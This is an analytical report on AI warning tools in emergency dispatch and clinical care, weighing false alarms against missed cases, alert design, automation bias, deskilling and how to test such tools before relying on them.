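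The last row comes from the 117 arrests that the model flagged and the Copenhagen dispatchers missed. There were about 25 false warnings for each of these arrests, which a warning could have helped the dispatcher recognise. True warnings in other calls also have some value if they arrive before the dispatcher has recognised the arrest. Some false warnings would change little because the dispatcher would already suspect an arrest.

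The model flagged a similar share of calls in the live Copenhagen trial, 5,242 of 169,049, or 3.1 per cent. ILCOR lists 654 confirmed arrests among the flagged calls, which is 12.5 per cent, but also gives the model's positive predictive value as 17.8 per cent. The two percentages seem to be based on different sets of arrests. By either figure, a smaller share of warnings was correct in the trial than on the recordings.

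### Comparing model and dispatcher on equal terms

In the 2019 study, the model found 107 more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers but raised about 1,570 more false alarms. The study therefore doesn't show whether the model was better at recognising arrests or only flagged calls on weaker evidence. A fair test would set the model's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the dispatchers, and then compare how many arrests each found.

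The dispatchers' false alarms were also hard to count. Blomberg and colleagues searched the dispatch logs for expressions such as "CPR" and "lifeless", and excluded phrases such as "not arrest". In the later trial, dispatchers working without warnings had a specificity of 99.6 per cent, or a third as many false suspicions as in 2014. The dispatchers may have improved, but the counting method may also explain part of the difference. There are few figures from other research to check these against. Of the 26 studies of dispatch protocols that Juul Grabmayr and colleagues reviewed, 20 reported only the share of arrests recognised.

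The comparison of times also favours the model, because a dispatcher was counted as recognising an arrest only when the dispatcher or the caller mentioned an arrest, CPR or a defibrillator, and the dispatcher may have suspected one earlier. Still, the biggest gains came in calls with slow recognition, where they would help most. The slowest quarter of recognitions took 99 seconds or longer for dispatchers and 72 seconds or longer for the model.

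In Sweden, the model's advantage over dispatchers was almost entirely speed. *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (Byrsell, Claesson, Ringh and co-authors, 2021) tested a model on 851 cardiac arrest calls. Within the first minute, the model recognised 305 of them (36 per cent) and dispatchers recognised 213 (25 per cent). By the end of the call, the model had recognised 729 and dispatchers 715. ILCOR gives the median time to recognition as 72 seconds for the model and 94 for dispatchers. In the 677 calls that both recognised, the model was 28 seconds faster on average, but the standard deviation was 92 seconds, so dispatchers were probably first in many of them.

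Byrsell and colleagues also ran the model at several false-positive rates, which changed how readily it flagged a suspected arrest. This matters for interpreting the first-minute result, because almost any model can recognise more arrests in the first minute if it is allowed to raise more false alarms. The possible benefit is large enough to be worth investigating. *Race against time* (Byrsell, 2024) reports about 6,000 out-of-hospital cardiac arrests a year in Sweden, with 12 per cent survival in 2022. If the model's lead held for all of them, it would recognise about 650 more arrests in the first minute each year. How many more people would survive depends on how dispatchers responded to the warnings.

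The Danish stroke study by Wenstrup and colleagues comes closest to comparing a model with call-takers on equal terms. The researchers looked for the threshold at which the model would find the same share of strokes as the call-takers, and the one at which its warnings would be correct as often as theirs. They set the working threshold between the two, at their harmonic mean (a kind of average that leans towards the smaller number). At that setting, on the 2021 test calls, the model found about 78 more strokes than the call-takers and raised about 500 fewer false alarms, so it did not find more strokes simply by warning more often.

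But that test left out 231,009 calls for which the call-taker had recorded no diagnostic category, because nobody could score the call-taker on them. Those calls included 679 strokes, nearly as many as the 757 in the test. The model found only 48.3 per cent of the 679, which lowers its sensitivity over all the calls to about 56 per cent. The test also credited call-takers with recognising a stroke only if they chose the stroke category and sent an ambulance with the right urgency, so a call-taker who suspected a stroke but sent a slower response counted as having missed it.

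How call-takers are scored can change a result by more than the model's whole advantage over them. Iversen and colleagues report that call-takers' sensitivity for stroke was 63.4 per cent when judged by the code they had selected, and 76.8 per cent under a revised method that does not rely on codes alone. Because of this, they did not compare their model with call-takers. They did test it on 14 strokes that call-takers had missed, too few to show much, and it found 9, or 6 when it had only the transcript.

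Their results also cannot show that the Norwegian model is better than the Danish one. The Norwegian model had higher sensitivity (80.6 per cent compared with 63.0), but it wrongly flagged 20.4 per cent of calls without a stroke, compared with 0.42 per cent for the Danish model. At least part of that difference comes from the choice of threshold.

Forecasts based on these accuracy figures also need checking. *Artificial intelligence in Emergency Medical Services dispatching* (Scholz, Collatz-Christensen and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much speech software might improve stroke detection in Copenhagen, where dispatchers detected 66.2 per cent of strokes. A later review, *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, gives the estimate as a 61 per cent increase in the detection rate. That would raise 66.2 per cent to about 107 per cent, which is impossible,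 so the estimate must have a different baseline or the review has misreported it.

### Weighing a missed case against a false warning

Let B be the benefit of a true warning, C the cost of a false one, and p the probability that the call is an arrest. A warning is worth giving when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If the benefit of a true warning is 99 times the harm of a false one, the service should warn whenever the probability of cardiac arrest is above 1 per cent. If the benefit is only four times the harm, the threshold is 20 per cent. The model's score can be used as this probability only if someone has checked that, for instance, about one in ten calls with a score of 0.10 are cardiac arrests.

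For B, a service should count only what the warning adds to the dispatcher's own judgment. Dispatchers recognised most of the arrests in the 2019 study, and in those a warning could only have saved time. In the 117 they missed, it might have led to CPR that nobody gave, though not in every case. Among the 106 calls with information about where the caller was, 9 callers could not get to the patient and 26 had to leave the phone to do so. Bystanders had seen the collapse in 61 per cent of the missed arrests, compared with 49 per cent of the recognised ones. Agonal breathing is common soon after a collapse and is associated with better odds of survival, so the arrests that a warning adds may contribute more to B than the average arrest.

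C depends on what the dispatcher does after a false warning. If the dispatcher only repeats a question about breathing, which takes 20 seconds, the 25 false warnings per missed arrest take a little over eight minutes in total, which is little time for a chance to save a life. If dispatchers act on only one in five of the useful warnings, the total rises to about 40 minutes for each one they act on. If every false warning brought the strongest ambulance response, Copenhagen would have sent 2,920 of them in a year, or eight a day, and other patients would have waited for those crews. Dispatchers also become less attentive to true warnings as false ones become more frequent.

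The decision to lower the threshold should depend on how many false alarms each additional true case would bring, because the average over all cases can stay low even when that number is high. At the threshold that Wenstrup and colleagues chose, the stroke model raised about three false alarms for each stroke it found. They report that it could reach a sensitivity of around 73 per cent and its warnings would still be correct more often than the call-takers'. That would add about 76 strokes. If the warnings were only just more often correct than the call-takers', it would also add about 1,240 false alarms, or 16 for each extra stroke, but the overall average would rise only to about five to one.

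Any tolerable threshold will miss some cardiac arrests. According to ILCOR, the caller had described normal breathing in 28 per cent of the arrests that the Copenhagen model missed. If the caller's description suggests that there is no arrest, a threshold low enough to flag the call would also flag a great many calls where there is none.

### Warning early on less evidence

A model that waits hears more of the conversation and makes fewer mistakes, but the patient goes without compressions in the meantime. During a call, the alternative to warning now is usually warning a little later, not staying silent as the formula above assumes. The system should therefore warn now if p times the benefit lost by waiting is greater than (1 − p) times the harm from the false warnings that waiting would avoid.

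Suppose the probability of a cardiac arrest is 10 per cent at second 40, and another 30 seconds of talk would settle whether it is one. If the chance of survival falls by 10 per cent a minute without CPR, waiting loses about 5 per cent of the benefit of a true warning. If a false warning does 1 unit of harm and a true warning does 100 units of good, waiting loses 0.10 × 5, or 0.5, of expected benefit and avoids 0.90 × 1, or 0.9, of expected harm, so waiting is slightly better. If a true warning does 1,000 units of good, waiting loses 5 to avoid the same 0.9, and the software should warn at once. In practice, another 30 seconds may not settle the question, which strengthens the case for warning early.

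The balance is different for stroke. Wenstrup and colleagues write that treatment is most likely to work well within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. Every delay matters a little, but a stroke warning near the end of the call can still change which ambulance goes out, whereas a cardiac arrest warning at that point may come just as the dispatcher is hanging up. A service that runs both models should therefore not copy the threshold or the timing from one to the other.

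To choose a setting, a centre can run the model on its own recorded calls and match them with a patient registry. For each possible threshold, it then counts the arrests found, how many of those the dispatcher had missed, the false warnings, and how many seconds into the call each warning would have appeared. The recordings must include ordinary calls in their true proportion, or the Bergen problem returns. They must also include enough arrests. If a model tested on 100 arrests has a measured sensitivity of 84 per cent, its true sensitivity could easily be 77 or 91 per cent. The centre can then check its choice by silent running, in which the system processes live calls but staff don't see its output.

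### Flags for callers who may not need an ambulance

Iversen and colleagues suggest that the same kind of model could also rule out stroke in some calls and so avoid unnecessary ambulance trips. In 41 calls where operators had wrongly suspected a stroke, the model correctly ruled it out in 9. But across the whole set of calls, it labelled 133 of the 684 real strokes as "no stroke". Using that label to downgrade calls could delay ambulances for those patients.

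A false flag is now worse than a missed one. If the software misses a call, the service sends an ambulance it would have sent anyway. A false flag can delay an ambulance for someone who needs one, for instance if staff follow Seattle's prompts and transfer the caller to a nurse line, a telephone service for less urgent callers. If delaying a needed ambulance is 200 times as bad as sending an unneeded one, the formula gives a limit of 200 ÷ 201, or about 99.5 per cent. The software should then flag a call only if the probability that the caller can do without an ambulance is above that limit.

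A model that flags calls as not needing an ambulance can have a high positive predictive value and still do more harm than good. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 hypothetical calls do not need an ambulance. A model with 80 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity would correctly flag 2,400 of these and mistakenly flag 140 of the others. Its flags would be correct 94 per cent of the time, far more often than Copenhagen's cardiac arrest warnings. If staff followed every flag, the service would save 2,400 trips but delay 140 ambulances that were needed. If one delay counts as much as 200 saved trips, the harm would be more than ten times the benefit.

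There is also little reason for the software to flag such a call before the dispatcher has finished asking questions. A few more questions take a minute at most, and they may reveal chest pain that the caller had not thought to mention.

Testing also takes more calls, because the dangerous errors are a small fraction of the flags. If reviewers check 500 flagged calls and find nobody who needed an ambulance, the true rate of these errors could still be as high as 6 in 1,000 (the upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of calls checked). To show the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 flagged calls and find no such errors.

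## Presenting the warning and keeping the decision with staff

The threshold determines how often the software warns staff, but a warning's effect also depends on what it says, when it appears and what staff are supposed to do about it. About four in five of Copenhagen's warnings were false, so a dispatcher would be right more often by ignoring every warning than by obeying every one. The service therefore has to get dispatchers to check each warning quickly, even though most will turn out to be false.

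### Alarms, prompts and instructions

The Copenhagen software's alarm, "Suspect cardiac arrest", names a possible condition but does not include instructions for what the dispatcher should do next.

A tool can remind staff of a question they haven't asked without making a diagnosis. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, is piloting such a tool, called Cora, on its 911 calls. Callers can't hear Cora, which ticks off the details the dispatcher has collected, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* adds that it logs notes and addresses and brings up guides and questions for the type of emergency, so dispatchers don't have to look them up in a binder. It doesn't replace the protocol or dictate what to ask. Neither report gives figures on whether dispatchers ask more of the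 right questions when they use it.

The more serious error for such a checklist is ticking a question that nobody asked, because the dispatcher may then never ask it. If Cora fails to tick a question that the dispatcher has asked, the caller may have to answer it twice. False ticks are a real risk with breathing, because Corti's experimental question tracker often mistook other speech for a breathing question.

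Cora's maker, Aurelian, also supplies Ava, which answers the county's non-emergency line by itself. In the first 48 hours of a storm in late 2024, the line received about 2,500 calls, and Ava transferred 149 of them to dispatchers as possible emergencies. Ava decides which callers reach a person at once, so it is not a support layer.

ChatCPR goes further and tells the caller how to do CPR. John Ayers, who co-led the research, describes its tests in *ChatCPR*, published in Sensible Medicine. His team ran general-purpose chatbots through simulated emergencies and scored their instructions against checklists. On average, the chatbots met 90 per cent of the basic criteria, such as saying where and how fast to press, and 70 per cent of a fuller list, which included letting the chest rise completely between compressions. The team then built ChatCPR to correct the failures, and it scored 100 per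 cent on both lists in the same simulations. This is weak evidence because the developers had used those simulations to find the failures.

The second test used recorded 911 calls in which dispatchers had coached someone through CPR. In a blinded comparison, the dispatchers met 85 per cent of the basic criteria and 63 per cent of the fuller list, compared with 100 and 99 per cent for ChatCPR. The test measured how complete the instructions were. Because the calls were recordings, it could not show whether ChatCPR's instructions would have led a frightened caller to start CPR sooner or press harder. It also did not test recognition of cardiac arrest, because the dispatchers were already giving CPR instructions.

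UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes ChatCPR as a tool to support dispatchers, not replace them, and Ayers wants live trials and human oversight first. ChatCPR could support dispatchers if they read its suggestions and chose which to pass on. If it speaks directly to the caller, nobody can stop a wrong instruction before the caller follows it.

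### A graded review of the clinician's plan

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, reads what the clinical officer types into the patient's record. It doesn't listen to the conversation, but its designers also had to decide when to interrupt a busy professional. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in unusual detail.

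Whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

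Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about a baby who "would have just gone home". She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a sign of a possible heart defect, and credited AI Consult with helping her catch the defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The software had no access to the sound of the baby's heart, so Njeri had to find the murmur herself.

Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, studied almost 40,000 visits in early 2025, with funding from OpenAI. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which visits had used it reviewed 5,666 records. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. But the reviewers often disagreed. When two of them rated the same record, their agreement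 on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also saw only the records, so they could have mistaken better notes for better care.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers for 14 days to measure patient outcomes. The researchers counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45 per cent lower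 to 8 per cent higher.

The trial therefore didn't show that AI Consult helps patients, but it can't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned the trial around a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, which was optimistic for a tool that only advises. Expert reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group, so better records are the firmest finding of both studies.

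Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They considered 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases.

### When to interrupt

The first version of AI Consult ran only when the clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then made it run automatically. In early tests, it reviewed the plan when the patient was leaving for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back, so Penda moved the review to when the clinician leaves a field.

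Some problems appeared only when clinicians used the system. In one version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new review of the section the clinician was still writing, which could bring up another red alert. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that simultaneous requests had slowed the system and that advice was arriving too late. Engineers reduced the average delay to under three seconds.

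A dispatcher has less time to reconsider, and the caller may hang up. A cardiac arrest warning therefore has to appear as soon as the score is high enough, where the dispatcher will notice it and can still see the address and the questions. The warning is useless once the dispatcher has started giving CPR instructions. A service could have the software withhold it if the dispatcher has already coded the call as a cardiac arrest, which would avoid some interruptions without losing any useful warnings.

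Penda also had to decide what to show when the software found nothing wrong. At first it showed nothing, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The green tick ended the waiting, but it can also reassure people too much. Korom and colleagues compared the last colour shown, or the colour that the control group would have seen, with the physicians' reviews:

| Last colour | Records with a diagnostic error | Records with a treatment error |
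|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours track quality, but reviewers judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error. In a dispatch centre, the word "listening" would be a safer sign that the software is running than a green tick, because a tick beside a call with no warning could look like confirmation that the patient is not in arrest.

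### Wording, and what to do next

A warning can name a condition, recommend a question or recommend an action. If it only names a condition, the dispatcher has to work out a response while listening to the caller. "Ask about breathing again" is clearer, but a caller who said "yes" a minute ago may say "yes" again. A better prompt would have the dispatcher ask for new information, for instance by having the caller say "now" each time the patient takes a breath, so the dispatcher can hear how far apart the breaths are.

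The service must also decide whether dispatchers should start CPR instructions after a warning only if the answer to a further question supports the warning, or start them unless the answer rules out an arrest. The second rule would save more time in true arrests but would also lead to compressions on more people who don't need them. European guidelines already tend towards the second rule for unresponsive patients with abnormal breathing, but they are not specifically about suspicions raised by software whose warnings are mostly false. A sensible compromise is to require one specific check after every warning and let the dispatcher decide what to do next.

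Hildt explains that dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial could agree with the alert, disagree with it or ignore it. Unlike a dispatcher who ignores an alert, one who disagrees has at least considered it. Requiring dispatchers to check the alert rules out ignoring it but still lets them disagree.

### Acknowledgement, overrides and pressure to comply

AI Consult requires clinicians to acknowledge a red alert, but they don't have to explain why they overrule it. A dispatcher should be able to acknowledge an alert with one keypress, and the dispatch screen should stay usable until they do. Written reasons can wait until after the call, because tired staff will accept a warning if overruling it takes much more work than accepting it.

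Requiring clinicians to acknowledge alerts changed little on its own at Penda. The company tracks the share of visits "left in red", meaning the software's last review of some part of the visit was still red. It also ran the software invisibly for the clinicians without access, to calculate the same rate for them. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, even though one group had to click through the alerts.

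Penda then began a campaign in which respected colleagues coached the others, managers discussed cases where a red alert had helped, and each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at 40 per cent in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from a statistically insignificant 4 per cent in the first month to 13 per cent. The later trial added no incentives or enforcement, which may be one reason clinicians did not act on so many good alerts.

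This is good evidence that a service has to work at getting staff to use advice. The ranking is harder to defend, because it treats every unresolved red alert as a failure by the clinician, although a few alerts are wrong and clinicians are right to resist those. By the end, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. The rate can't show whether they fixed every real problem or some of them learned to write whatever turns the alert yellow.

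Staff can feel pressure to comply even without any ranking. Hildt describes the worry that clinicians will follow a system they can't question, for fear of a lawsuit if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong. A dispatch centre creates the same incentive if it investigates only the calls in which a dispatcher rejected a correct warning. Managers should also review correct rejections and treat them as good work. With a model like Copenhagen's, these would far outnumber the rejections of correct warnings.

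### Whether to show reasons

The argument against explaining a warning is that staff don't need a reason if the warning only prompts them to check. People look for a fire when a smoke alarm sounds, even without an explanation. A dispatcher can likewise question the caller, whose answers provide the evidence for a cardiac arrest. On this view, an explanation would only give the dispatcher more to read.

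Hildt, by contrast, argues that Copenhagen's dispatchers couldn't engage with the software's classification and could only decide whether to rely on it. She suggests that this helps explain why they tended to disregard the alerts, though she notes that nobody has studied their reasons and that poor training or the many false alarms could also be responsible. The smoke alarm comparison is weakest in the calls that matter, where the dispatcher has already checked and the caller has said that the patient is breathing. Most warnings are false, so an alarm without an explanation gives the dispatcher no reason to doubt this caller.

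Hildt adds that any explanation would have to appear instantly and be easy to judge. The best option is to show a few of the caller's words, such as "lips are blue", beside the warning. The dispatcher can see at once whether the speech recogniser made an error, and can ask about the patient's colour instead of repeating the question about breathing. However, words that affect a score aren't always medical evidence. For example, showing a dispatcher "ambulance", the most influential word in the Danish stroke model, wouldn't help.

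Longer explanations have helped specialists who had time to read them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The gains from seeing only a diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, were too small to distinguish from chance.

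The list was also risky. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for the answer without reasons and about 30 per cent for the step-by-step version. These percentages rest on few cases, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only 4 to 7 of the 20, depending on the format. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and take most of a minute to read, which is too long for a dispatcher who is listening to a caller.

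Other research casts doubt on explanations as a safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations don't consistently prevent people from following wrong advice and sometimes make them trust it more. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians saw explained predictions about hospital admission and complied with 86 per cent of them on average. The researchers concluded that the clinicians relied on the system too much, even when it was wrong.

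A dispatch centre can therefore reasonably use unexplained warnings if each one comes with a check that can produce new information. Showing staff a short quotation from the call is worth testing, mainly to help them choose the next question.

### When people follow wrong advice

A service can truthfully say that staff make the final decision even if they nearly always do what the software suggests. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

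Dratsch and colleagues showed how strongly wrong AI suggestions can influence radiologists in an experiment summarised by *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

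Those radiologists worked from still images, whereas *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested software that listens to a conversation and displays possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the software and some without. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the software and 62.3 per cent without it. Consultations took about 11 per cent longer with the software. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with its manufacturer, Medsys AI.

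The researchers also ran the assistant invisibly in the consultations without help, to see how often doctors made the same mistake on their own. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time. When doctors hadn't seen it, their first diagnosis still matched it 38.8 per cent of the time. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Many instances of apparent deference may therefore be cases that both doctors and software get wrong, and an experiment without this comparison will tend to exaggerate automation bias.

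Experience seems to protect people somewhat from misleading AI advice, but the evidence is inconsistent. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), an index of automation bias was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. A value above 1 means the advice was misleading them. Yet among the ten clinicians who saw explained predictions, the more experienced ones complied more.

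Warning people that AI can make mistakes has limited effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), volunteers sorted patterns of dark and light cells with software that gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. People without the software got about 4 per cent of those patterns wrong. People with it got 35 per cent wrong, or 32 per cent if the researchers had told them that it could make mistakes. A slide about the limits of AI in annual staff training is unlikely to do better.

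These experiments probably overstate the risk that dispatchers will defer too readily to Copenhagen's alarm, because in most of them the advice was usually right and trusting it was reasonable. Dispatchers who see mostly false warnings have reason to distrust them, and in the live trial the alerts hardly changed their behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, found research in which clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, and research in which they dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it fail. Deference is the greater danger when advice is nearly always right. AI Consult's red alerts are close to that reliable, and a flag that a caller doesn't need an ambulance would be too.

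The absence of a warning can also mislead staff. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a professional follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a professional fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The experiments above mostly test errors of commission. On the Copenhagen recordings from 2014, dispatchers recognised only 10 of the 146 arrests that the model missed, so if they had ruled out an arrest whenever the model gave no warning, they would have recognised only 10 fewer by the end of the call. The loss could be much larger if dispatchers waited for the warning before acting on their own suspicion.

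### Hospital alerts and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when staff pay less attention to warnings after seeing many false or unhelpful ones. Penda had this problem during testing, when red alerts for gaps in the patient's history appeared so often that the company had to relax the rule that triggered them. Hospitals have more experience with it, especially from software that looks for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or for patients who are getting worse.

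The Epic Sepsis Model, which came with a widely used American hospital record system, performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It flagged 6,971 of them, or 18 per cent, but found only a third of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics to only 183 of the patients it found, so it flagged 38 stays for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

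Copenhagen's model is not much better by this measure, with about 32 warnings for each arrest that dispatchers had missed. But a dispatcher can check a warning with one question while the caller is on the line, whereas a hospital doctor may have to find the patient, read the chart and order blood tests. Dispatchers may therefore be able to tolerate a number of false alarms that would be unworkable for doctors.

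A sepsis warning system called TREWS did better. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. TREWS had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. In a companion paper, the group reported that clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those.

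The comparison was not randomised. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove such differences. The senior researcher also founded a company that sells the system. Still, the response figures help explain the contrast with Epic's model. Clinicians had to confirm or dismiss each alert, and enough alerts were right to make this worth their time.

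Kaiser Permanente, a Californian hospital group, kept most alarms away from the ward. Its software monitored patients for signs of deterioration, and specially trained nurses at a remote site reviewed each alert before contacting the hospital. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared flagged patients in hospitals that had the system with similar patients in hospitals still waiting for it. The risk of death within 30 days was 16 per cent lower with the system, but this study was not randomised either.

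A large dispatch centre could copy this by sending cardiac arrest warnings to a supervisor, who listens in and interrupts only if the suspicion seems right. Copenhagen's eight to ten warnings a day would be manageable. But the nurses at Kaiser had hours to act, and a supervisor who joins mid-call may need half a minute to catch up. In a cardiac arrest, that delay could cancel out all the time the software saves, so the dispatcher should get the warning at the same time as the supervisor.

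### Loss of skill

Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, and they cite a study of Polish endoscopists. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after. Patients and workloads may also have changed, so the introduction of AI may not explain all of the decline.

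AI Consult may have had the opposite effect. The share of visits in which the software's first review was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the AI group but stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among the other clinicians. Clinicians in the AI group seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them, but nobody tested whether the improvement lasted without the software. In the experiment with dark and light cells, people who had worked with faulty advice kept making some of the same mistakes after the advice stopped.

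A dispatcher may hear a cardiac arrest only once in three shifts. With so little practice, dispatchers who get used to waiting for the warning could become worse at recognizing arrests themselves, and nobody might notice until the server failed. Regular simulated calls without the software would maintain the skill and show whether it was slipping. Dispatchers would also need to hear how real calls turned out. Even that may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from results that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

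### Signs that human control has become nominal

An override rate is informative only when compared with how often the advice is wrong. About four in five warnings like Copenhagen's are false, so dispatchers who judge each call on its merits should reject about that share. If they accept nine in ten, they are deferring to the software, and if they reject nearly all of them, they are ignoring it. Even a rejection rate of 80 per cent doesn't show good judgement if dispatchers reject true and false warnings equally often, so the service has to calculate the rejection rate separately for each.

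Decision times need to be interpreted with the same care. A useful check takes perhaps 20 seconds. If dispatchers usually close the warning within two seconds and ask nothing more about breathing, they are not checking. But a quick dismissal is fine if the dispatcher had just counted the patient's breaths, so reviewers have to listen to what the dispatcher asked before and after the warning.

Dispatchers may also defer to the software when it gives no warning, which is harder to detect because there are no clicks to count. One sign would be dispatchers recognising fewer arrests in calls without a warning than in similar calls during silent running. Another would be dispatchers starting CPR instructions just after the warning in calls where they used to start before it. If dispatchers are worse at recognising arrests during an outage than they were before the service bought the software, they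 have come to depend on the software.

Other signs appear in how the service treats disagreement. Staff may start giving the same two-word reason for their overrides, or a dispatcher may be unable to recall a recent case in which they rejected a warning and a manager supported the decision. The panel review in Kenya is a good model for checking this. The panel judged whether each clinician had been right to follow or reject the advice, so it could also identify cases where clinicians followed advice they should have rejected.

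## Testing whether the warning changes recognition and speed

Before relying on these warnings, a service has to find out whether dispatchers who see them recognise more cardiac arrests, or recognise them sooner. Cheaper tests that measure only the software's performance can't show this.

### From recordings to a trial

A service can test in four stages: on recorded calls, in silent running, with a few supervised dispatchers, and in a randomised trial.

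Testing on recordings puts no caller at risk, and the service can try every threshold on the same calls. But no dispatcher saw a warning during those calls, so the recordings can't show how dispatchers would have responded. Published results don't always make this limit clear. EENA's report on the French and Italian pilots describes Corti's software as analysing conversations in real time, but the report's accuracy figures come from recordings. The French test used 232 calls, 117 of them arrests, so the gain of 5.5 percentage points is about six patients. The French centre planned to go live in early 2020, and the Italian service had no plans yet to change how its dispatchers worked.

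The same report overstates the Danish model's lead by comparing figures in different units. It gives the French and Italian figures in percentage points, but the Danish figure as a 42.3 per cent reduction in undetected arrests. That matches the 107 extra arrests the model detected as a share of the 253 that dispatchers had missed. In percentage points, the Danish gain is just under 12.

Silent running, with the alerts hidden from staff, would have exposed Copenhagen's undersized server before the trial began. It also shows how much the warnings could improve recognition. If dispatchers already recognise 90 of every 100 arrests that the software flags, its warnings can add at most ten. Copenhagen had about 40 flagged arrests a month that met the trial's rules, so three months would have given a rough estimate. Silent running is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the warnings help,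 but a service can't defend it indefinitely, because in some calls it will withhold a correct warning from the dispatcher.

Next, a few dispatchers can use the warnings while a supervisor listens and steps in if needed. The service can see whether the dispatchers notice the alert, know what to do next, or start waiting for it. This stage is too small to measure a benefit, because even 200 shifts would produce only about nine warnings of arrests that the dispatcher would have missed. Dispatchers may also be more attentive than usual with a supervisor beside them.

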